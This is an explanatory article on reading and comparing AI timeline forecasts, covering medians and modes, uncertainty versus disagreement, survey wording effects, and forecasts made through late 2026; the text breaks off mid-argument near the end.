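# How to weigh short and long AI timelines when forecasters disagree

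## What is an AI timeline, and what does it mean for forecasters to be split?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone. The usual milestones are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, and transformative AI, which changes civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. People define both terms differently, so a date means little without a definition of the milestone. The forecasts come from surveys of AI researchers, prediction markets, models that extrapolate from computing power, and individuals who weigh all of these sources. Timelines matter for planning because a research programme or a doctorate may take five years to produce results, and its value depends on whether the milestone comes first.

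Some informed forecasters, the short-timeline group, put even odds on human-level AI arriving within about five years, while the long-timeline group's even-odds date is fifteen or more years away. The meaning of "short" and "long" has shifted. *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT, a short timeline meant ten to twenty years and a long one meant no AGI for at least thirty. Many long-timeline forecasters now expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years.

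### Reading a timeline

A full timeline is a probability distribution, which gives a probability for each possible arrival date. One way to graph it shows the chance that the milestone arrives in each year, and usually looks like a lopsided hump. Another is the cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the milestone has arrived by each year. This curve never falls, because it adds up the chances for all the years so far.

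Most of the numbers people quote can be read from the cumulative curve. The median is the year it crosses 50%. The 80% interval runs from the year it crosses 10% to the year it crosses 90%. The mode, or most likely year, is at the top of the hump, which is also where the cumulative curve is steepest.

Ord reads these numbers off a curve by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee known for short timelines. The curve forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The mode is 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo has since moved to earlier dates, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Ord also divides the curve by US presidential term, with 28% for the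 current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On these numbers, a planner who heard "2030" and prepared only for the next term would have about a 65% chance of being wrong.

Confusing the mode with the median has already made one change in forecasts look larger than it was. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in 2027. They later added a note saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. When they published new forecasts, several newspapers reported a large shift to later dates. The AI Futures Project's reply, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, points out that the Washington Post had compared the old mode with Kokotajlo's new median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030,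 so counting from 2027 added a year to the shift.

Other papers had used another number, the date that the group's computer model gives when every input is set to its median. That date can differ a good deal from the median of all the model's results. Suppose a milestone needs several steps in a row, each with some chance of a very long delay. At least one step will probably overrun, so the median total time is longer than the sum of the steps' median times.

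### Why timelines lean late

Nearly all these curves rise steeply on the early side and have a long tail on the late side. This is partly because nothing can arrive before today, but there is no latest possible date. Forecasters also tend to think they could be off by some factor, not by a fixed number of years. Someone whose best guess is ten years may think progress could be twice as fast or half as fast, which would put arrival five years earlier or ten years later.

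Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argued in 2025 that the chance of AGI per year is fairly high until about 2030 and then drops sharply, with the remaining probability spread thinly over decades. The computing power used to train leading systems had been growing more than fourfold a year, and Patel argued that chips, electricity and money could not support that growth beyond this decade. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and the easy improvements there would run out too. The argument is weaker if AI itself speeds up the search for better algorithms, as many short-timeline forecasters expect.

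### Group S and Group L

In a hypothetical split between two groups of forecasters, everyone in Group S has a median of 3 years from now, and everyone in Group L has a median of 20. Both groups use a lognormal distribution, meaning the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation is 1 in natural log years for both. One standard deviation is a factor of about 2.7 in either direction, so Group S puts roughly two thirds of its probability between 1.1 and 8.2 years, and Group L between 7.4 and 54.

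For a median of m years, the probability of arrival within t years is

P(T ≤ t) = Φ(ln(t/m)),

where T is the waiting time and Φ is the cumulative curve of the standard bell curve. For five years, Group S gets Φ(ln(5/3)) = Φ(0.51), or about 70%. Group L gets Φ(ln(5/20)) = Φ(−1.39), or about 8%.

| Years from now | Group S: chance of arrival by then | Group L: chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
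| 1 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 50% | 3% |
| 5 | 70% | 8% |
| 10 | 89% | 24% |
| 20 | 97% | 50% |
| 50 | over 99% | 82% |

The 80% intervals are 0.8 to 10.8 years for Group S and 5.6 to 72 years for Group L. The modes are much earlier than the medians, at 1.1 and 7.4 years, and each group gives only a 16% chance of arrival by its own mode. Patel's falling yearly probability also appears here. If nothing has arrived yet, Group S gives about a 24% chance for the third year but only 16% for the tenth.

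The mean is a poor summary of a curve like this because a few very long waits pull it well past the median. It is 4.9 years for Group S and 33 for Group L. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", the average includes an infinite wait, so there is no finite mean. The median is much less affected by long waits and by "never". If Group L put 5% on "never" and scaled down its other probabilities to fit, its median would move only from 20 to 21.4 years, though the late end of its 80% interval would move from 72 to 101. With 10% or more on "never", the cumulative curve would not reach 90% at any date, so the interval would have no late end. For simplicity, both groups give "never" no probability.

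### Uncertainty, disagreement and camps

When people call forecasters "split", they may be conflating three things: how uncertain each forecaster is, which is the width of that person's curve; how much forecasters disagree, which is how far apart their curves are; and whether those who disagree fall into distinct groups. Ten forecasters who all answer "ten years, give or take a factor of five" are very uncertain but don't disagree, while ten who are each nearly certain of a different year disagree despite having little uncertainty.

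A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, separates individual uncertainty from disagreement. Pick a forecaster F at random, then draw an arrival date from that forecaster's distribution. The variance of the result (its average squared distance from the mean) is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. With X for the logarithm of the waiting time,

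Var(X) = E[Var(X | F)] + Var(E[X | F]).

Suppose half the forecasters belong to Group S and half to Group L. Each forecaster's variance is 1, so the average variance is 1. The group means are ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 20 = 3.00, each about 0.95 from the midpoint, so the variance of the means is 0.90. Adding the two gives a total variance of 1.90. A bit more than half of this comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty, and the rest comes from disagreement between the groups.

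These shares depend on the scale. In plain years, disagreement makes up only about 17% of the total variance, because most of the variance comes from Group L's long late tail. Log years are the better choice when forecasters think in multiplicative factors, but a claim like "half the uncertainty is disagreement" should always include the scale.

Economists use the same identity when they combine forecasts of inflation. Knüppel and Krüger (2021), in *Forecast Uncertainty, Disagreement, and the Linear Pool*, write it with a weight wᵢ for each forecaster, whose own mean is mᵢ and variance vᵢ:

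v = Σ wᵢvᵢ + Σ wᵢ(mᵢ − m)²,

where m is the weighted average of the means. The weights matter. With three quarters of the weight on Group S, the disagreement term falls from 0.90 to 0.67, although nobody has changed their mind.

Evidence from economics is against using the spread of people's best guesses to measure how uncertain the future is, even though best guesses are easier to collect than full distributions. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, studied a European Central Bank survey that collects both. They found little tendency for uncertainty and disagreement to move together. Uncertainty depended heavily on the forecaster, with some people persistently giving wider ranges than others, while the amount of disagreement depended heavily on when the bank ran the survey.

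Disagreement is an imperfect measure of uncertainty partly because some surprises would affect everyone's forecast at once. Lahiri and Sheng show in *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* that total uncertainty equals disagreement plus the expected variability of these shared shocks. Disagreement is therefore a better measure when the environment is stable and the forecast doesn't look far ahead, and AI timelines meet neither condition. For example, Ord notes that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut Western companies off from their biggest source of chips. That could push back both groups' forecasts, and the risk would be just as large if the groups closely agreed on a date.

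The opposite mistake is to assume that people disagree when they are describing different parts of the same curve. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 years to 100. Someone with that distribution can truthfully say both that the world might change within a few years and that ten to twenty years is more likely than a few. Even forecasters with far-apart medians can have curves that overlap a lot. Ord notes this about the 2023 curves of Kokotajlo and two other researchers, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil. In the invented example, about a third of the area under Group S's hump also lies under Group L's.

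A variance cannot show whether forecasters fall into distinct groups. If their medians were spread evenly on a log scale from 1.5 to 40 years, the disagreement term would be 0.90, the same as for an even mix of Groups S and L. Many of the evenly spread forecasters would have medians near 8 years, whereas nobody in Groups S and L does. Telling the two cases apart requires the individual forecasts, or at least a plot of them.

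### Why nobody can wait and keep score

In most forecasting, people resolve disagreement by waiting, comparing the forecasts with what happened, and trusting the forecasters who did best. Calibration is central to this comparison. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Knüppel and Krüger apply the same idea to stated ranges, requiring that a forecaster's stated variance equal the squared error on average. Both definitions depend on having many forecasts, because a frequency such as 70% can't be computed from one event.

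The European Central Bank has surveyed forecasters every quarter since 1999, about 50 of them on average, on inflation, growth and unemployment. The outcomes for its one-year-ahead questions are known soon enough to build up a record of accuracy. Rich and Tracy used that record to test whether distance from the other forecasters was related to accuracy, and found that those who stood further from the rest were less accurate.

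AGI has no such record. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, describes it as a one-time event that has not occurred, so there are no resolved forecasts to check. Even AGI's arrival might not settle which group had the better forecast. If it came exactly four years from now, Group L would have given a 5% chance of arrival by then. That would not prove Group L wrong, because events that well-calibrated forecasters give a 5% chance happen one time in twenty. Group S's curve is only 3.5 times as high as Group L's at that point, so an observer who began with even odds on the two groups would end up about 78% confident in Group S, after the decisions that depended on the answer had already been made.

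Forecasters can still earn a record on nearer questions about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several kinds of forecaster on 18 months of progress. But Sarma and colleagues warn that someone may be well calibrated on whether a system will pass a given test score by a given date, and poorly calibrated on when AI will match people in general. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but that researchers still have to learn how this success declines on other kinds of question. Sarma and colleagues also find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give AI researchers, who know the field, and superforecasters, who have proven records in forecasting tournaments.

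## Where do forecasters stand at the end of 2026, and do they form two camps?

By December 2026, some of the best-known forecasters expected AI to take over AI research within about a year. The latest large expert surveys, all conducted before the autumn, still had medians near 2050 or later. Many forecasts fell between these extremes.

### The earliest dates

The AI Futures Project moved furthest. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues reported that they all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would choose AI researchers alone over a team of the best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

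Their main reason was a report by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

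They then projected the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement linearly gave July or September 2027. The share of research and development tasks that Anthropic has automated pointed to late 2027, and staff reports of how much AI helps them pointed to mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. They published quickly and warn of possible modelling errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

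Other forecasters changed their views in the same weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to the METR report, including those of many sceptics. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, said in a podcast interview that there is about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). That forecast is compatible with different medians. On a lognormal curve like Group S's, with a standard deviation of 1, it implies a median of about a year and a half. Someone who thinks that rapid progress will either start soon or stall for a long time could make the same forecast with a much later median.

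Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon'*). By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) traces the forecast to an interview in the Wall Street Journal's magazine and gives the date as 2028 or perhaps 2029. Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026.

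Since 2020, users of the forecasting site Metaculus have answered the question *When will the first general AI system be devised?* In the second half of 2026, before the November updates, their median answer was November 2030, with a 25% chance of arrival by March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036. Their median for a "weakly general" system was September 2027. The main question requires robotic as well as intellectual abilities, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* considers too strict.

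### The middle and later dates

In February 2026 the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its participants. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly, the middle half of the medians for AGI ran from about 2032 to 2037. In the essay for Forethought, Ord gives a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with about a 20% chance in the next five years. Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-founded the research group Epoch AI, has long argued for later dates. His median for full automation is now 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

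The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the April and May 2026 survey, the median expert forecast AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median respondent gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the experts' median answers together gives AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Without the assumption, their median would be in the late 2050s.

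The largest survey of AI researchers dates from autumn 2023. The research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals when machines would outperform human workers. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the answers. With the original method of averaging, the pooled median was 2047 for automating every task and 2110 for automating every occupation. Part of that difference comes from how the questions were worded. The forecast time until every task is automated fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so a new round could produce quite different results.

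| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or stated date | Range or other probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, no slowdown | 2027 | – |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, no slowdown | – | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence, no slowdown | – | About 1 in 3 within a year |
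| Shane Legg | Nov 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | Before 2028 | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Oct 2026 | AGI | 2028 or 2029 | – |
| Dwarkesh Patel | Nov 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 | – |
| Metaculus users | Second half of 2026 | General AI, including robotics | Nov 2030 | 25% by Mar 2028, 75% by Oct 2036 |
| 59 AI safety leaders | Feb 2026 | AGI | – | Middle half of medians: about 2032–2037 |
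| Toby Ord | 2026 | Transformative AI | 2038 | 80% interval: 3 to 100 years |
| Ege Erdil | Nov 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | About 20% for AI beyond any human expert before 2029 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | – |
| LEAP experts | Apr–May 2026 | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | All tasks | 2047 | 20% by 2031, 80% by 2110 |
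| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | All occupations | 2110 | 20% by 2051, 80% by 2843 |

The ranges in the last column measure different things. Ord's range shows his own uncertainty. The safety leaders' range shows how much their medians differ, but not how uncertain each leader was. The researchers' ranges come from pooled curves, which combine each researcher's uncertainty with the disagreement among them.

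Some people dispute how much we can learn from a date for AI capabilities. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. On this view, someone could accept Hassabis's date for AGI and still expect the economy to take decades to adjust. The LEAP experts also seem to separate capabilities from effects. On average they gave about a 70% chance that by 2040 AI would be at least as important as electricity, the typical "technology of the century", but their other answers imply only a roughly 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

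### Is there a gap in the middle?

The medians in the table are spread out rather than clustered into an early camp and a late one. Counting from December 2026, they are about one year away for Lifland and colleagues, two or three for Hassabis, four for Metaculus, five to ten for the safety leaders, 12 for Ord, 14 for Erdil, and 21 to 24 for LEAP. From Metaculus to LEAP, each is at most about 1.5 times as far away as the one before it. Erdil, who usually represents long timelines in debates, now falls just short of the 15-year threshold for the long-timeline group.

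This is only weak evidence against camps, because the milestones differ and the table mixes individual forecasters with whole surveys. Only a large set of individual answers to the same question could show whether many forecasters fall in the middle.

Forecasters have also moved in and out of the groups. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 that July and 2035 by November, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It was still 2035 in January 2026, well outside the short-timeline group. By April Lifland had brought the median forward by about a year and a half for a nearer milestone, AI coders worth more to an AI company than all its human software engineers (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November 2026 Lifland was among those expecting AI to take over AI research in 2027.

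The Metaculus median also moved both ways. In 2020 it was about 50 years away, and by February 2025 it had moved up to April 2030. In October 2025 the estimate on the same question (Barnett, 2020) was October 2033, and the median later returned to 2030. People with fixed loyalties to a camp would probably not move this much, but two camps could both move in response to the same news and still stay apart.

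### The two piles in the researcher survey

The best evidence for two camps comes from the 2023 researcher survey. Each respondent gave either the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, or its chances of arriving by three given years. Analysts fitted a cumulative probability curve to each person's answers. Adamczewski then picked a single year and plotted a histogram of each respondent's probability of arrival by then.

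Most respondents gave very low probabilities that all occupations would be automated by 2040 or 2060, and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, answers formed two large clusters, one near 0 and one near 1, and Adamczewski calls opinion "extremely polarised". For the automation of all tasks, answers did not form two strong clusters in any year.

Forecasters' probabilities can cluster near 0% and 100% even when their medians form a single group. If the medians are spread smoothly around 2090 and each forecaster is confident to within a few years, then when asked for the probability by 2090, those with earlier medians will answer close to 100% and those with later ones close to 0%. Few will answer 50%, even though many medians are near 2090.

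To make this exact, let the logarithms of the forecasters' median waiting times follow one bell curve with standard deviation τ, and give each person's own curve a standard deviation of σ. For a date at the centre of the medians, a randomly chosen person gives the probability

p = Φ(τZ/σ),

where Z is a draw from the standard bell curve. If τ = σ, the answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If τ is smaller, they gather around 50%. If τ is larger, they pile up at both ends. So the shape of the histogram depends on how much forecasters disagree compared with how uncertain each of them is.

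The survey's raw answers give rough values for σ and τ. Among respondents asked for years, the median answers for all occupations were 40 years for a 10% chance, 70 for 50% and 100 for 90%. A lognormal curve with an 80% interval of 40 to 100 years has a σ of about 0.36. The middle 70% of respondents' 50% dates ranged from 20 to 200 years, so τ is about 1.1. With τ about three times σ, roughly two thirds of respondents should give a probability below 10% or above 90% for a date near the middle.

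For all tasks, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years, so σ is about 0.9. The middle 70% of the 50% dates ran from 7 to 50 years, so τ is about 0.95. Because σ and τ are nearly equal, the histogram should be almost flat, with about 22% of respondents giving probabilities below 10% or above 90%.

This reproduces the contrast Adamczewski found without assuming any camps. The calculation is rough, because it treats three median answers as if one person had given them and leaves out the respondents who were asked for probabilities. There may still be camps among the researchers, but the piles alone are poor evidence for them. The curve fitting could also add a little to the piles. For one respondent who gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%.

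Researchers have found clearer clusters in opinions about danger than in timeline forecasts. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two broad viewpoints, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Experts with these viewpoints also differed on how important AI safety is. A person with either viewpoint could still expect AGI soon or late.

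### When two groups make two humps

Another test is to average everyone's curves and look for two humps. This can miss a real split, because wide individual curves fill in the gap between the groups. An equal mixture of two normal curves with the same standard deviation has two humps only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart.

The reason is in the shape of a bell curve, which bends downward within one standard deviation of its centre and upward beyond it. For the standard bell curve φ, the second derivative is

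φ″(x) = (x² − 1)φ(x),

which is negative when x is between −1 and 1. Halfway between two equal bell curves, the mixture is level by symmetry. If both centres are within one standard deviation of the halfway point, both curves bend downward there and their average has a peak. If the centres are further away, both curves bend upward and the average has a dip.

Groups S and L each have a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, and their centres are ln(20/3) = 1.90 apart. An equal mixture of the two has one hump because that distance is just under 2. It peaks at about 7.7 years, although no forecaster in either group has a median near that date. The peak is flat, only 9% higher than the curve at 3 or 20 years. Plotted in ordinary years, the mixture also has one hump, but it peaks much earlier. A second hump would appear on the log scale only if Group L's median were more than about 22 years.

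A plot of the individual medians would show this split, with half the forecasters at 3 years and half at 20. Even if medians within each group varied by a factor of about 1.5 either way, the groups would be almost five standard deviations apart on that plot. The averaged curve instead shows how much probability the forecasters together give to each date.

In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil forecast when AI could replace 99% of that year's fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away. In the essay for Forethought, Ord points out that their curves overlap. The curves have the same general shape, stretched by different amounts. If we roughly approximate each forecast with a lognormal curve with a standard deviation of 1, Cotra's curve shares more than half its area with each of the other two, and Kokotajlo's and Erdil's share about a quarter.

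Each of the three medians is also about three times the one before, so they are almost evenly spaced on a log scale. The average of the three stand-in curves has one hump. Without Cotra, the centres of the remaining two curves are 2.3 standard deviations apart and their average has two humps, though the dip between them is slight. Whether these forecasters look like a range or like two camps therefore depends on whether Cotra is included.

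By November 2026, the gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts had narrowed from 36 years to about 12 or 13. The ratio between the waits they forecast had not shrunk, because Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence within about a year, while Erdil's median was about 14 years away. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he had anticipated. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough to need a serious plan.

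### Who gets asked

Whether forecasters seem to form camps can depend on who is surveyed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a forecasting survey by AI Digest, which recruited its 421 participants mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% by 2040. The 2023 researcher survey used the same name for its question about tasks, and its pooled median was 2047. Some of the difference comes from AI Digest's survey being later, but people who follow a newsletter about fast AI progress are also more likely to expect fast progress.

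The safety leaders' survey has a similar problem. The middle half of their medians covered only about five years, while in the researcher survey the middle half of the medians for automating all tasks or occupations ran from about 2045 to after 2120. Different questions and dates may explain some of this difference, but the safety leaders are also a small community whose members share many concerns and read much of the same work. The LEAP panel, Ord and Erdil gave forecasts in or near the gap between these two surveys, which on their own look like two camps.

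Public attention can also make forecasters with middling timelines seem rarer than they are. Suppose that forecasters' medians are spread evenly on a log scale from 1.5 to 40 years, so that a third are below 4.5 years, a third are between 4.5 and 13, and a third are above 13. If forecasters in the outer thirds are four times as likely to be invited on a podcast as those in the middle, only one guest in nine will come from the middle third. Listeners would hear two camps, even though there is no gap in the full range of forecasts.

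The opposite error, hiding disagreement, comes from surveying only one community or publishing only a group's median. A median of 2050 could come from a hundred people who all say 2050, or from two equal groups who say 2035 and 2065, plus one person who says 2050. For this reason Adamczewski recommends showing the middle half of individual answers around any pooled curve. In the researcher survey, with tasks and occupations combined, the median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, but a quarter gave less than 1% and another quarter gave more than 60%.

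## How much of the split comes from asking different questions?

Part of the spread between forecasts comes from the wording of the questions. The best evidence is in AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, because respondents were randomly assigned different versions of a question. Large random groups should have nearly the same opinions on average, so if their answers are far apart, the wording is the likely cause. When a podcast guest's date differs from a survey median, we can't tell from the comparison whether the difference comes from the wording or the person.

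### Tasks and occupations

For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and 15% took part. According to its *FAQ*, the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to answer.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports two forecasts of full automation. One group of 1,714 respondents forecast when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). Another group of 774 forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption, and both excluded roles where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury member.

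The pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of automating every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, or 2110 in Adamczewski's recalculation. Counting from 2023, 2047 is 24 years away and 2116 is 93 years away, almost four times as far.

This order is backwards, because occupations are made of tasks. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so full automation of labour should be at least as likely by any given year as the automation of all tasks. Yet the pooled chance of automating all occupations by 2051 was only 20%, while the chance for all tasks was over 50%.

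Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and do not know its cause. It exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys. They suggest several possible reasons:

- Only the tasks question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Before the occupations question, respondents dated the automation of four jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to go. Thinking about hard cases may have pushed their dates back.
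- Some may have included physical work under "occupations" but not under "tasks".
- Some may have thought that full automation required companies to adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

The last misreading is easy to make. For example, Sarma and colleagues say in their RAND study that the occupations question requires economic deployment as well as capability.

The 69-year gap is large compared with other differences in the survey. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the forecast date for automating every task moved by 13 years between those rounds. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others.

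Adamczewski found that the tasks result has been reported far more widely, so most readers have seen only the earlier of the two dates. Adamczewski's pooled curve combines both versions and has a median of 2073. That median is a reasonable summary if both questions describe the same event and the wording just pushes answers one way or the other, but it isn't a forecast of either event if they describe different ones.

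*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which reports the results of AI Impacts' next round, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The respondents answered in 2024, so even this round predates the events of 2026.

### Years or probabilities

The surveys also vary what respondents have to supply. Half of them give the number of years until a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half give its chance of arriving within three fixed periods. The two formats ask about the same curve, but the second produces later forecasts. Adamczewski lists the median answers from 2023:

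| Milestone | Respondents gave | Median answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Years | 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20, 90% at 50 |
| Every task | Probabilities | 10% at 10 years, 30% at 20, 50% at 40 |
| Every occupation | Years | 10% at 40 years, 50% at 70, 90% at 100 |
| Every occupation | Probabilities | 0% at 10 years, 2% at 20, 10% at 50 |

For tasks, the 50% point is 20 years away in the first format and 40 in the second. Grace and colleagues also found a doubling, from 17 years to 34, after fitting and pooling the curves. For occupations, answers in the second format never reached 50%. A lognormal curve through the last two points would reach it after about 230 years, compared with 70 in the first format, though this extrapolates far beyond the periods in the question.

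The effect also appears for single jobs. The median respondent in one half gave a 50% chance that retail sales jobs would be automated by 2043. In the other half, only about 15% of respondents put their 50% date later than 2043.

Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The formats may produce different answers because a person who must name a year for a 90% chance has to assume that the milestone will almost certainly arrive eventually. A person who gives probabilities can answer 0% or 2% without considering when the milestone would become likely.

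Comparisons over time should therefore use one question format. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, gives medians of 50, 100 and 200 years until there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, respectively, of full automation of labour. In 2023 the same format produced 40, 70 and 100 years. Comparing the years given in 2016 with the probabilities given in 2023 would show a 10% chance at 50 years in both, and would hide the move to earlier dates.

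### How large is the effect of wording?

The law of total variance, which separated uncertainty from disagreement in the invented example, can also separate the effect of wording from real differences of opinion. Among respondents who gave years, the 50% dates had a standard deviation on the log scale of about 0.95 for tasks and 1.11 for occupations. The variances are therefore about 0.90 and 1.23, and their average, 1.07, measures disagreement among people who answered the same question.

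The medians of 20 and 70 years are ln 3.5 = 1.25 apart on a log scale. In an even mix of the task and occupation questions, the difference between them adds (1.25/2)² = 0.39 to the variance. The choice between asking for years and asking for probabilities doubles the wait for tasks. If it does the same for occupations, it adds another (ln 2/2)² = 0.12. Wording then accounts for 0.51 of the total variance of 1.58, or about a third, and disagreement among the researchers accounts for the rest.

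This estimate is rough and applies only to these four versions of the question. In public debate, where forecasters choose their own milestones, the share of the split that comes from asking different questions could be larger. Suppose Group S had been thinking of tasks and Group L of occupations. If the survey's factor of 3.5 applied to Group L, its median on Group S's question would be 5.7 years instead of 20. That would remove about two thirds of the distance between the groups on the log scale without anyone changing their mind.

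But forecasters can also disagree widely when they answer the same question. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil did so in 2023, and their medians differed by up to a factor of ten. Sarma and colleagues also conclude that definitions explain some but not all of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

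### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median of 2050 for AGI is often the main evidence for long timelines, so the exact question matters. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system would have to do this on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of equivalent human labour.

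Some of these conditions are easier to meet than those in the 2023 researcher survey, which included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. Others are harder, because a single occupation that resisted automation would delay AGI, and a system that a company kept for its own use would not count.

In a footnote to the same post, the institute gives a different definition: the first year in which a commercial system beats the best human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. This raises the standard from the 90th percentile to the best people, but drops the cost limit and the requirement to succeed in every occupation. Forecasters would give an earlier date under this definition if they expect AI to take decades to succeed in a few occupations, and a later date if they expect it to be good at everything long before it beats the best people.

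The panel also decides whether AGI has arrived. Panellists forecast whether more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, in what year. This avoids having to test a system in every occupation, but if panellists are slow to recognise AGI, the forecast date will be later than the date AGI arrives.

### A vote share is not a probability

The institute's first LEAP report, in 2025, misread another question about panellists' opinions. The question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each as the best match. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%. The report presented this predicted share of the panel as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

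Critics, including the blogger titotal, pointed out that the question had asked for a share of votes. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" answers 23%. Another might give the same answer because they see a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. The first forecaster thinks a majority for "rapid" is impossible, while the second gives it a 23% chance.

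If V is the share choosing "rapid" and a forecaster's average for V is 23%, Markov's inequality limits the chance of at least half the panel choosing it:

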